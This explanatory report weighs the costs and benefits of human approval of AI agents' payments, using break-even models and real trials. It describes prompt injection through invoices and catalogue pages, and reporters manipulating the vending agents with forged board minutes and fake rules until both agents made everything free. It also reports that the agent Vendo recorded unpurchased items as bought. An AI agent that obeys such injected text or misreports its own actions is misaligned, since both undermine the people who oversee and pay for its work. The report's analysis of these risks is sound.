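# Does Human Approval of AI Agents' Spending Pay for Itself?

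## What agents can spend, and the dispute over approval

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or filling in forms on a website. In 2026, agents can also spend money. Consumers use them to buy goods, firms use them to pay suppliers, and some agents operate crypto wallets. Human approval means that a person must agree to a payment before the money moves. Payment companies, AI developers and the firms that use agents disagree about how much human approval to keep. Some argue that firms that require it will lose to rivals that do not. Others argue that mistakes, theft and manipulation justify requiring approval.

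### How an agent spends money

An agent spends money in three steps. It chooses a purchase or a bill to pay, a payment tool carries out the transaction, and money leaves a person's or firm's account. Software that stops after the choice only gives advice. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, draws the line at the power to start or materially shape a transaction under delegated authority. By that definition, a simple script that can move money out of a wallet may qualify, while a portfolio assistant that explains a risk report does not, however capable it is.

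The payment tool is often a separate product from the agent. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the payments company MoonPay had built PayBox, a wallet that users connect to ChatGPT or Claude so the chatbot can book flights or shop on Amazon. MoonPay engineer Neeraj Prasad said that agents working for non-technical customers could previously look up options and prices but not buy anything.

OpenAI followed in November with its own wallet for shoppers, announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a purchase works. The user adds a card once. When the agent finds something to buy, the user reviews the items, the total and the choice of card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a token, a stand-in card number with its own expiry date and security code, and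 the charge goes to the real card.

A business may approve a supplier's invoice in its accounting software and still need an employee to pay it on the supplier's website. In October 2026 Visa and two billing companies, BILL and Billtrust, announced a pilot in which an agent makes that payment. Bramwell (2026), in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, reported that the agent starts and completes payment of invoices the buyer has already approved. No person authenticates the payment itself, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026). Demand for this is modest so far. In a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses, reported by the trade publication PYMNTS in *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026), 31% wanted their bank's AI to track expenses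 and bills and 21% wanted it to pay them.

Agents can also pay in crypto tokens, without a bank or a card network. Gong describes x402, a system from the crypto exchange Coinbase that sends stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar) over the ordinary web protocol, so an agent can pay for data or an online service when it requests it. A bank would require an account and identity checks before any agent could transact. Public blockchains already let software-controlled wallets deal directly with financial programs, so Gong expects agents to try out finance there first, but does not consider it safer.

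### Forms of approval

Firms and payment providers have four main ways to control an agent's decision to pay:

- Approval of every payment: a person looks at each purchase and agrees to it before the money moves.
- Approval above a set amount: the agent pays small sums alone, and a person decides on the larger ones.
- An automated check: software, often another AI model, allows or blocks the payment before it happens.
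- Review after the fact: the payment goes through, and someone examines the record later to dispute the charge, recover the money or correct the agent's instructions.

An agent has full delegation when it pays without a person approving each payment, even if fixed limits or automated checks remain. A firm that relies only on an automated check, or only on later review, has delegated fully. A firm that requires human approval only above a threshold has delegated fully below it.

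ChatGPT Wallet requires approval of every payment. Inside firms, thresholds are more common, though size is not the only trigger for review. PYMNTS's *Tungsten Automation Says Scale Will Keep Humans in the Payment Loop* (2026) describes routine supplier payments running automatically, while large sums, unusual countries and other exceptions can still go to a person. Some firms combine a threshold with an automated check. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals*, a help page from a company that sells expense software, explains how to let an AI reviewer approve employee expenses below an amount such as $1,000, or from low-risk merchants, while people review the rest. Firms that review payments afterward need good records, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates some of these. If someone disputes a transaction, the records can show what information each participant had, according to Fortune's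 *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026).

Fixed caps and lists of allowed sellers can accompany any of these arrangements. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) listed spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements as separate settings for the user to choose. Caps don't require anyone to review payments, but they only enforce the rules the firm thought to write down. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the case of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier, only for the agent to accept a cheaper quote from another seller. The payment is under the limit even though nobody agreed to it.

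Forms of approval also differ in what the person agrees to. In the BILL pilot, the buyer has already approved the invoice when the agent pays it. If a person gave that approval, the payment still has meaningful human approval, even though nobody is present when the agent pays. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Harvard Kennedy School fellow Wagman (2026) predicts a looser form, in which people approve the instruction rather than the transaction. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, similarly quotes the company as expecting users in time to delegate purchases entirely, within limits on amount, category or period that they approve in advance. This is full delegation with limits, because the shopper agrees to a rule without seeing the purchase.

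The workload depends heavily on the form of approval. If a firm's agent makes 10,000 payments a month, approving every payment requires about 450 human decisions each working day. Ramp says its AI reviewers pass only 10 to 15% of expenses to a person, and at that rate the firm would have 1,000 to 1,500 decisions a month. That figure comes from Ramp's own marketing and covers employees' expenses, so the share might be very different for a firm paying supplier invoices.

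### The two claims

One argument against approval is that it takes time on every payment, including the great majority that are fine, because someone has to read the request while the agent waits. Wagman calls an agent that needs consent for every purchase "a faster checkout button, not an agent". Many users may also tire of approving payments. In *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026), Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, says Visa expects most transactions to involve a person at first. He then imagines a customer who has approved a thousand of them and whose agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, advises that making users consent to a seller's terms before each purchase would reduce risk more effectively but would make the product less attractive.

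On this view, competition turns the inconvenience of approval into a threat to the firm. As agents get cheaper and handle more payments, an hour of a reviewer's time costs the same as before, so approval takes up a growing share of the cost of each transaction. A rival without that cost can make purchases too small to justify a review, pay at three in the morning, charge its customers less and put the savings into growth. If the advantage persists, the firm that kept approval shrinks or abandons it, however much it prefers caution.

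Defenders of approval can accept that it is slow. They argue that one bad payment can cost more than many reviews, and that agents make bad payments in at least two ways. First, agents make mistakes that no spending limit would stop. Goodwin gives the example of an agent booking a connecting flight that matches every instruction but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. Second, attackers can trick agents into sending them money through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an invoice or a web page. Agents that pay bills are exposed to this because they have to read documents from strangers.

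Firms divide authority among several employees partly to guard against fraud, so that the person who orders goods is not the one who pays for them. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company can undo this separation by giving one AI access to email, procurement, accounting and payments, and someone who manipulates that agent may then need no one else's help to commit fraud. Firms also require approval when no agent is involved. In PYMNTS's article on corporate cards, 57% of surveyed chief financial officers required two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments.

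People make both claims more confidently than the direct evidence supports. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports a survey that gives each some support. Darwinium, which sells fraud prevention, polled 500 fraud, risk and security leaders in the United States and Britain. On average, they estimated that their organisations lost $4.5 million a year to attackers using AI and $3 million a year in revenue by blocking legitimate bots. Of those polled, 48% let legitimate agents in by default and relied on monitoring afterwards. Darwinium's Michael Rodriguez said that financial technology firms would likely win more customers than banks if they could absorb this fraud better while keeping things easy for the user. His forecast is close to the claim that cautious firms lose, but it comes from a vendor and depends on the winners handling fraud well. The survey also concerns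 other people's bots, so it doesn't measure how often a firm's own agent pays the wrong party or whether a person would have noticed.

The claims conflict less than they seem to, because both can be true of different payments. A few minutes of review are wasted on a $4 box of pens but probably well spent on a $40,000 invoice from a supplier with new bank details. The break-even payment lies somewhere between them, and above that size, reviewing a payment saves the firm more than the review costs. The argument from competition depends on the same comparison. If approval saves a firm more than it costs, dropping it makes the firm poorer and brings no extra growth. The exception is a tail loss, a rare loss large enough to outweigh many ordinary ones, because a firm exposed to one can appear to be ahead of its competitors for years.

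### Three separate questions

People who argue about approval are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether controlling an agent's spending pays for itself, whether human approval is the control that does so, or whether the controls that pay for themselves for a firm are enough to protect everyone else.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that some control over agents is worthwhile. Wagman wants to end approval of each purchase, but wants instructions that specify which trade-offs the user accepts and when the agent must check with the user, for instance before buying anything nonrefundable. OpenAI pairs its plan for full delegation with spending limits and stronger safeguards. Gong goes further and argues that the economic value of agents comes from enlarging the set of actions that people can safely delegate, which makes limits a source of that value. So a finding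 that uncontrolled agents lose money would not contradict most advocates of full delegation.

There is much more disagreement about whether the control should be a person. Losses from agents' mistakes are a reason to check their payments, but software can do the checking too. Ramp, which sells AI reviewers, says they enforce a company's policy with 99% accuracy and give a far better return than human review. It also says they catch 15 times as much out-of-policy spending as "non-AI alternatives", which may not mean attentive human reviewers. Still, defenders of human approval have to show that a person stops bad payments that a cheaper automated check would let through. But a checking model that reads the same poisoned invoice as the agent might also be misled by it.

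A control is privately profitable when it is worth its cost to the firm that pays for it, but some of the harm from a bad payment may be an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who causes it. Suppose a platform lets its agents buy without approval, and a consumer disputes a credit card purchase because the agent chose badly. Goodwin notes that in practice the merchant bears the loss in such disputes. Large merchants can push it back onto the platform by contract, but small ones often lack the leverage. The platform could then correctly find that approval does not pay for itself, even though the shops its agents buy from would have wanted someone to check the purchase.

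## Work out when an approval pays for itself

A firm pays for every review, but a review saves money only when the payment is bad and the reviewer stops it.

### The break-even condition

Three numbers multiplied together give the expected saving: the chance that the payment is bad, the catch rate (the share of bad payments that a reviewer stops), and the loss the firm would bear if the payment went through. The cost is a sum of three others: the reviewer's time, the cost of delay, and the profit the firm loses when the reviewer wrongly refuses a good payment. Review pays when

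p × k × L > c + d + w

where p is the chance that the payment is bad, k is the catch rate, L is the loss, c is the cost of the reviewer's time, d is the cost of delay, and w is the average profit lost to wrong refusals per payment reviewed.

The simplest version of this rule, the cost-loss model, dates from the 1970s and uses only the chance of a fault, the loss it would cause and the cost of checking. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to checking answers for faults, where a 30% chance of a fault justifies a review that costs 20% of the loss but not one that costs 40%. That assumes the reviewer finds every fault. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, allows for a reviewer who misses some. Under its rule, review is worthwhile when its cost plus the expected loss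 from the remaining errors is less than the expected loss from accepting the software's reading without review. Subtracting the expected loss from the remaining errors from both sides gives p × k × L > c. The rule also implies that some reviews never pay for themselves, however unreliable the software, such as a $2 check on a $1.50 payment. The paper lists queueing delay and errors introduced by the reviewer as omissions from its rule, and d and w represent them here.

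### A firm with 10,000 payments a month

Suppose a firm's agent makes 9,900 payments of $100 and 100 payments of $10,000 each month. The other inputs are also assumptions, and none comes from a real firm:

- 0.5% of payments are bad, whatever their size.
- The firm bears the whole loss from a bad payment.
- A reviewer stops half of the bad payments.
- A review costs $2, which is two minutes of an employee who costs the firm $60 an hour.
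- Delay and wrong refusals cost nothing.

Without any review, the firm can expect to lose $9,950 a month, with $4,950 lost on the small payments and $5,000 on the large ones. Its choices compare as follows.

| Policy | Monthly cost of review | Loss prevented | Result compared with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Review everything | $20,000 | $4,975 | $15,025 worse |
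| Review only the $10,000 payments | $200 | $2,500 | $2,300 better |

Each review costs $2 of the reviewer's time. One payment in 200 is bad and the reviewer catches half of the bad ones, so it takes 400 reviews, or $800, to stop one bad payment. Approval therefore pays for itself only when the payment is larger than $800.

The same inputs also give a break-even chance for a payment of a given size. A $100 payment is worth reviewing if the chance that it is bad is above 4%, and a $10,000 payment is worth reviewing if the chance is above 0.04%. A firm that can tell risky payments from ordinary ones should therefore not set its threshold by size alone. For example, a $100 payment to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday may well have more than a 4% chance of being bad.

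The saving from reviewing large payments comes irregularly. The firm can expect one bad $10,000 payment every two months, and its reviewer will stop one about every four months. In nearly half of all quarters, the reviewer would stop none, so a manager who judged the policy on one quarter's results could easily cancel a control that earns $2,300 a month on average.

Wrong refusals can change the answer more than the other costs, because the loss they cause grows with the payment. Suppose the reviewer also refuses 1% of good payments, and each refusal loses the firm a profit worth 10% of the payment. For every $100 reviewed, the firm saves 25 cents and loses 10 cents, before counting the reviewer's time. The break-even payment rises from $800 to about $1,330. At a refusal rate of about 2.5%, the gain and the loss cancel, and no payment is large enough to justify a review.

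A bad reviewer can also make a good system worse. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated people reviewing some decisions by an environmental model that was 92.7% accurate on its own. With a reviewer who was 70% accurate, the combined accuracy was 84.2%, even though the rule for choosing which decisions to review took the reviewer's weakness into account.

### Why "everything or nothing" is the wrong argument

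This firm does better by reviewing only the 1% of payments that carry half of its expected loss than by reviewing every payment or none. Those reviews take a little over three hours a month, compared with more than 330 for reviewing everything. Looking only at the average payment would hide this benefit, because that payment is $199, far below the break-even payment, and reviewing it costs $2 but prevents only 50 cents of loss. Advocates of full delegation would be right if the only alternative were to approve every payment, since reviewing nothing leaves the firm $15,025 a month better off than reviewing everything.

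The right amount of review also depends on the stakes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* varied the cost of a missed case in the same simulation. When a miss cost 5 units, sending some cases to a person cost slightly more than full automation, at 0.275 against 0.268 per case. It was 19.2% cheaper when a miss cost 10 units, and 78.4% cheaper at 100 units. The share of cases sent to a person rose from 1.7% and levelled off at 44%, so reviewing everything was not justified even when misses were very expensive.

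At the other end of the scale, some agents make payments of a fraction of a cent. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) measured real agent payments on x402, the stablecoin system described earlier, and found a median of $0.007. A $1 review would cost 143 times that. They then used simulated traffic with the same price levels to test a detector that flags suspicious payments for a person to review, and it cost $138 to protect $18 of payments. When they varied the median payment, the detector broke even near $0.05.

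That figure and the $800 above come from different comparisons. Srivastava and Paul compare the cost of running the detector with the value of all the payments it covers, while the break-even condition compares the cost of review with the loss it prevents. By their measure, reviewing everything in the worked example looks cheap, at $20,000 to cover $1.99 million of payments, but it loses the firm $15,025 a month.

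For tiny payments, they propose having a person examine the agent instead of each payment, once enough evidence has built up against it. Grouping small payments could similarly make them worth reviewing in an ordinary firm. If the agent pays one supplier $100 twenty times and the payments are either all good or all bad, one review of the supplier covers $2,000, which is above the break-even payment.

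### When errors spread

The break-even condition treats each payment as a separate event, but an agent may repeat an error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that can place orders of up to 50,000 rupees without asking. One vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and pays 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. The overcharge on any one order is at most about 8,300 rupees, but a person who noticed it on the first order would have prevented the other 39 as well.

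To capture this, Darapaneni and colleagues let a be the share of actions that no one reviews. Each review costs c, and each unreviewed action does an expected harm h, which grows as more of the surrounding actions go unreviewed. The strength of that spread is b. The average cost per action is

T(a) = (1 − a)c + ah(1 + ba)

The first term is the cost of reviewing the share 1 − a. The second is the harm from the rest, and it rises faster than a because a appears in it twice. Multiplying out gives T(a) = c − (c − h)a + bha², a U-shaped curve whenever b is above zero. Its slope is −(c − h) + 2bha, and setting the slope to zero gives the cheapest share to leave unreviewed:

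a* = (c − h) / (2bh)

If errors do not spread, b is zero and the curve is a straight line, so the cheapest policy is to review everything if h is larger than c and nothing if h is smaller. This all-or-nothing rule is therefore right only when errors do not spread and all actions carry the same risk. When errors spread, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. The firm should still review everything if h is at least c. It should review nothing if h is below c/(1 + 2b), because the formula then gives a share above 100%.

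The book's example needs a correction. With b at 1.5, it says that an agent whose harm per action is "a third of review cost" should go unreviewed 78% of the time. The formula gives 78% when h is 0.3 of c, but 67% when h is a third of c, so the firm should review a third of the agent's actions instead of about a fifth. An agent with h at 0.8 of c should go unreviewed 8% of the time, as the book says.

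The model also assumes that the reviewer stops every error. If the reviewer stops only a share k, and the errors that get past a reviewer do not spread, the numerator becomes c − kh. For the $100 payments in the worked example, h is 50 cents, k is one half and c is $2, so the lowest-cost share to leave unreviewed is 1.75/b. If b is below 1.75, the firm should still leave all the $100 payments unreviewed. If b is 3, which means that harm per payment quadruples when no one reviews any of them, the firm should review about 42% of them. It would save about $2,600 a month compared with reviewing none, even though no single review would pass the break-even test on its own.

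In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that agents' errors come in clusters. In records of 163 coding-agent sessions and 950 runs of a separate benchmark, taking earlier errors into account improved predictions of later ones. The analysis was exploratory, and none of the agents was making payments. The researchers then simulated a supervisor who can take over from an agent and hand control back. The supervisor was in control 0.9% of the time when errors spread half as strongly as in the baseline, and 73.6% of the time when they spread one and a half times as strongly. Raising the fixed cost of human control from three quarters of its baseline to one and a quarter cut the share of time under human control from 76% to 13.7%.

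In Yan and colleagues' model, a supervisor does best to check closely after an error and less closely after a stretch without one. For payments, that could mean a week of full review after each bad invoice. This policy depends on the supervisor learning of errors as they happen, which the model assumes. The purchasing agent's overcharges went unnoticed until the end of the month, so a supervisor following this policy would have had no reason to step in before then.

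### What other models of oversight cost leave out

Several other researchers have weighed the cost of human attention against the cost of errors, each simplifying a different part of the calculation. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) comes closest to modelling a firm's payments. It uses records of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company to simulate an agent that always chooses the most common next step but passes uncertain or high-value steps to a person. Its cost formula assigns a low fixed cost to each step the agent takes alone, a higher one to each step it passes to a person, and a penalty to each unreviewed error.

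Under a strict rule for involving people, 55.6% of purchases went through without an unreviewed departure from what the company's staff had actually done, and each purchase averaged 3.02 human decisions. Under a looser rule, the figures were 49.6% and 2.26. The stricter rule needs about 13 more human decisions for each additional purchase without such a departure, or about $25 at $2 a decision. That would be worth paying on a $10,000 order but not on a $20 one, yet the formula applies the same penalty to both. It also counts every human decision as correct, so it doesn't include a catch rate. The simulated agent is much cruder than current AI agents, so its error rates are weak evidence of theirs.

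The $2 price of a review leaves out the cost of delaying the reviewer's other work. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) calculates a break-even chance of error by dividing the cost of a reviewer's time by the loss and by how effective the review is. This is the condition above in another form, except that the cost of time includes the delay to everything else in the queue. In one of the paper's simulations, riskier work became more common, the queue grew, and the chance of error that justified a review rose from 10.6% to 32.9%, so reviewers passed more doubtful work just when there was more of it. If invoices piled up at the end of the month and tripled the cost of a review, the break-even payment in the worked example would rise to $2,400. The paper's model leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting good work.

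A fixed catch rate is another simplification. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. Depending on that number, the safest policy sent 64% to 72% of the agent's actions to the reviewer, and sending all of them let more dangerous actions through. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, which Turan did not test on people. If real reviewers do tire, reviewing 9,900 small payments could lower their chance of catching a bad large one.

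Firms sometimes set an accuracy target instead of measuring results in money. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calculates the smallest share of an agent's output that people must review to reach such a target. If the agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of its errors and the target is 80%, they must review at least 85% of the output. The formula doesn't account for losses, and in the worked example it would send reviewers to the wrong payments. Raising the share of good payments from 99.5% to 99.6% would require reviewing 40% of payments. Reviewing only the $10,000 payments would raise the share to just 99.5025% but capture half of the available saving. Insurers have more reason to count losses, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) presents an underwriting model that puts human oversight where it reduces expected claims and tail loss.

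### The inputs that firms rarely know

The arithmetic is easy, but a firm will seldom have the numbers to do it. Even the chance of a bad payment is hard to estimate from someone else's data. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), some AI models handled purchases reliably while others repeatedly accepted dishonest charges, so a rate measured for one model may be badly wrong for another.

A firm's own records can also be misleading if people have already corrected the agent's errors. Azevedo calls this masking, and gives the example of an agent that is right two thirds of the time and has a reviewer who catches 70% of its errors. The finished work is right 90% of the time, which makes the agent look 35% better than it is. In the worked example, a firm that reviewed every payment would find that 0.25% of its completed payments were bad. If it took that for the agent's own error rate, it would put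 the break-even payment at $1,600 instead of the correct $800, and stop reviewing payments between those amounts even though reviewing them saves more than it costs.

An unbroken record of good payments is weak evidence of a low error rate unless the record is long. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in 1,000, a firm needs about 2,995 cases without an error, according to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. Invoices from one supplier tend to be right or wrong together, so a firm would need more cases if many came from the same supplier.

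By the same formula, the firm in the worked example can justify ending review of its small payments much sooner than its large ones. Reviewing the $100 payments costs more than it saves once the chance of a bad one is below 4%, and 74 clean payments are enough to show that. The agent makes that many in less than a day. For the $10,000 payments, the chance has to be below 0.04%, which takes about 7,500 clean payments to show. At 100 a month, that would take more than six years, and the firm would probably have replaced the agent several times by then.

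Guessing the error rate wrongly can be expensive. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) told an AI reviewer that errors in the drafts were a tenth as common as they really were. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none. Lijo calculates that where checking is worthwhile, trusting an AI ten times too much costs nearly five times as much as trusting it ten times too little, and so advises erring towards suspicion.

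That advice does not suit the firm in the worked example, because most of its payments are not worth checking. If the firm believed the error rate was 0.05% instead of the actual 0.5%, it would set the break-even payment at $8,000, still review the $10,000 payments, and lose nothing. If it believed the rate was 5%, it would set the break-even payment at $80, review everything, and be $17,325 a month worse off than with the right threshold.

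The remaining inputs are no easier to find. A firm's accounts do not show the catch rate, because a bad payment that a reviewer approved looks like a good one until someone complains. They also do not show the profit lost when a reviewer wrongly stops a purchase. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from unreviewed actions and the strength of spread "are not estimated anywhere". They suggest that firms start by logging a week of an agent's actions and marking which were reviewed and which did harm.

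## Estimate losses from the agent's own mistakes

Even when no one is trying to steal from a firm, its agent can waste money by ordering the wrong item, paying the wrong amount, paying an invoice twice, accepting a bad deal or buying more stock than the firm will use. To use the break-even condition, the firm has to estimate how often these mistakes happen and how much each one costs.

### How much a mistake costs

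In the worked example so far, the firm loses the full amount of a bad payment. That overstates the loss from most honest mistakes, because the firm usually gets something for its money. If the agent pays $100 for goods it could have bought for $80, the loss is $20. If a supplier refunds a duplicate payment or takes back a wrong item, the firm loses little more than the staff time spent sorting it out.

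At an error rate of 0.5%, the firm's agent makes 50 mistakes a month. The following breakdown of those mistakes is an assumption, like the other inputs.

| Mistake | Number a month | Share of the payment lost | Equivalent in whole payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor bargain | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Overstocking | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Wrong item | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Wrong amount | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Duplicate payment | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
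| All mistakes | 50 | 40% | 20 |

The average mistake now loses 40% of the payment, which raises the break-even payment from $800 to $2,000. Without any review, the firm can expect to lose $3,980 a month instead of $9,950. Reviewing the $10,000 payments still leaves the firm better off, but by only $800 a month instead of $2,300. Theft needs a separate estimate, because a thief usually keeps the whole payment.

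### Project Vend

Much of the public evidence on agents that buy things comes from small businesses that Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, sets up for AI agents to run. The first was a shop in the office lunchroom of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers two phases of the trial. The agent, a modified version of Claude named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

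The shop lost money in phase one. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid, according to the company's first report, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*. Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items. Someone approving the cube order might well have agreed to it, since the loss came from the selling price Claudius set later.

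For phase two, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links for collecting a customer's money before ordering. It also told Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made the quotes higher and the waits longer. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even as the business opened in New York and London. Anthropic counts these enforced procedures among the changes that helped most. But it changed several things at once, and customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so it's unclear from the profits how much any one change contributed.

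Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so a person always checked its purchases. The profits therefore don't include what Claudius would have lost on any bad orders that person refused, which is the masking Azevedo describes. A firm that copied the tools but dropped the approval could do worse.

Anthropic assigned a second agent, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash, to approve what the first agent gave away, so no person had to. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the whole price rather than part of it. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite its AI manager.

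A firm that counted only bad payments to suppliers would miss losses of this kind. The worked example covers only outgoing payments, so a firm whose agent could also issue refunds would need a separate estimate for those.

Anthropic's staff also tried to manipulate the agent for fun. During a vote on the CEO's name, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had backed a colleague's suggestion. Claudius accepted this and announced that the colleague, Mihir, was the shop's elected CEO. The people running the trial had to restore Seymour Cash.

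In November 2025, reporters at the Wall Street Journal took over the testing, which Joanna Stern described in an article republished by To Vima. Nearly 70 journalists could message the first version of the agent, which ran on an older Claude model. One sent more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then declared a free-for-all. Another cited a fake company rule, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

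The second version used a better model and added a manager agent named Seymour Cash, and for a while it refused price cuts. Then a reporter presented forged board minutes suspending the manager's approval authority. Both agents accepted the minutes and made everything free again.

The $1,000 loss is poor evidence of what an ordinary firm would lose, because dozens of customers were trying to break the shop and lost nothing when they failed. The head of Anthropic's testing team also told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the models the company offers its users.

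*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a 2026 test in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to mislead Vendo, an Andon Labs purchasing agent. Vendo resisted a similar trick, rejecting a request on forged hotel letterhead, but it made ordinary mistakes when dozens of requests arrived at once. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the goods were due. A firm relying on Vendo's own records would have undercounted the agent's mistakes.

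### A shop and a café

Andon Labs gave an agent much more money in April 2026. The startup signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave the agent, Luna, a company credit card, and told it to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit (SFist, 2026). The founders did not expect the business to be lucrative. Luna forecast a profit within three months (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

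The shop, Andon Market, opened with odd stock. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) lists two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and candles in many sizes and scents. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna also listed tungsten cubes, the sort of item that had lost Claudius money a year earlier.

By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. These figures come from an SFGATE reporter's visit, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). They are weak evidence about the quality of Luna's purchases, because much of the money may have gone to rent. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* puts the rent at $7,500 a month, so five months would come to $37,500. If Andon Labs charges the rent to Luna's budget,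 rent accounts for nearly all of the $40,000 drop. The reporter also wrote that people still rubber-stamped Luna's decisions. If so, the shop was not an example of full delegation.

One loss at the shop came from an employee. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna, the shop's agent, approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew its approval. This did not block the card, and the employee bought the snacks anyway.

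Andon Labs' café in Stockholm is a clearer example of overstocking. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that within a month of opening the café had spent more than $16,000 and taken in $5,700 in sales. Mona had ordered 6,000 napkins, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reported that it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. In November, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many of those days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded revenue.

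On some days Mona ordered the bread too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. A payment reviewer could not have caught this, because there was no payment to review. Each time, the firm lost that day's profit on sandwiches, which was probably more than the price of the bread.

Andon Labs' Hanna Petersson blamed the repeated orders on the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Once earlier orders fall outside it, the agent has no record of them and buys again. Steel.dev's description of Andon Labs' earlier simulation of a vending business offers some evidence against this explanation. It says that agents' failures had no clear link to a full context window, and that the agents had unlimited external memory. The cause matters to a firm choosing a remedy, because a stock list that is always in view would fix a memory problem cheaply but would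 help less if the agent had the facts and reasoned badly from them.

An agent that reorders from a wrong stock count will overstock or run out without making any mistake of its own. Starbucks dropped an AI stock-counting tool after nine months, following reports of miscounts (Rogelberg, 2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*).

### How often agents and people make mistakes

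A firm can't turn these shops' profits into an error rate, because a shop with few customers loses money even if every payment is correct. A newer trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has the same problem (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Three leading AI models each started five real businesses, and each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. All 15 lost money, $2,742 in total, before counting the cost of running the models. One model, Claude Fable 5.2, advertised heavily, and a reviewer would have seen a series of ordinary advertising bills, none obviously wrong.

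People also make mistakes in this work, so a fair estimate compares the agent's mistakes with theirs. The comparisons from these trials are mixed. In the original vending simulation, the best models of 2025 earned thousands of dollars on average, compared with $844 for a human baseline, according to IntuitionLabs. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that he doubted people could do much better than its agents at running a real vending machine. In the trial with 15 businesses, Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into purchases, while Faisal puts the typical rate for businesses run by people at about 4%. All three comparisons concern success at selling, which may have little to do with accuracy in paying invoices.

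A firm can measure that accuracy itself. Petersson advises large companies to run an AI copy of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. For payments, the firm could give the agent last quarter's orders and invoices, with no power to pay, and compare its decisions with what employees paid. Someone who doesn't know which decision came from the agent should settle each disagreement. Otherwise the firm would repeat a weakness of Pal and Bhattacharya's simulation, which treated the employees' choices as correct. The firm should also check a sample of the cases where the agent and the employees agree, because both can be wrong.

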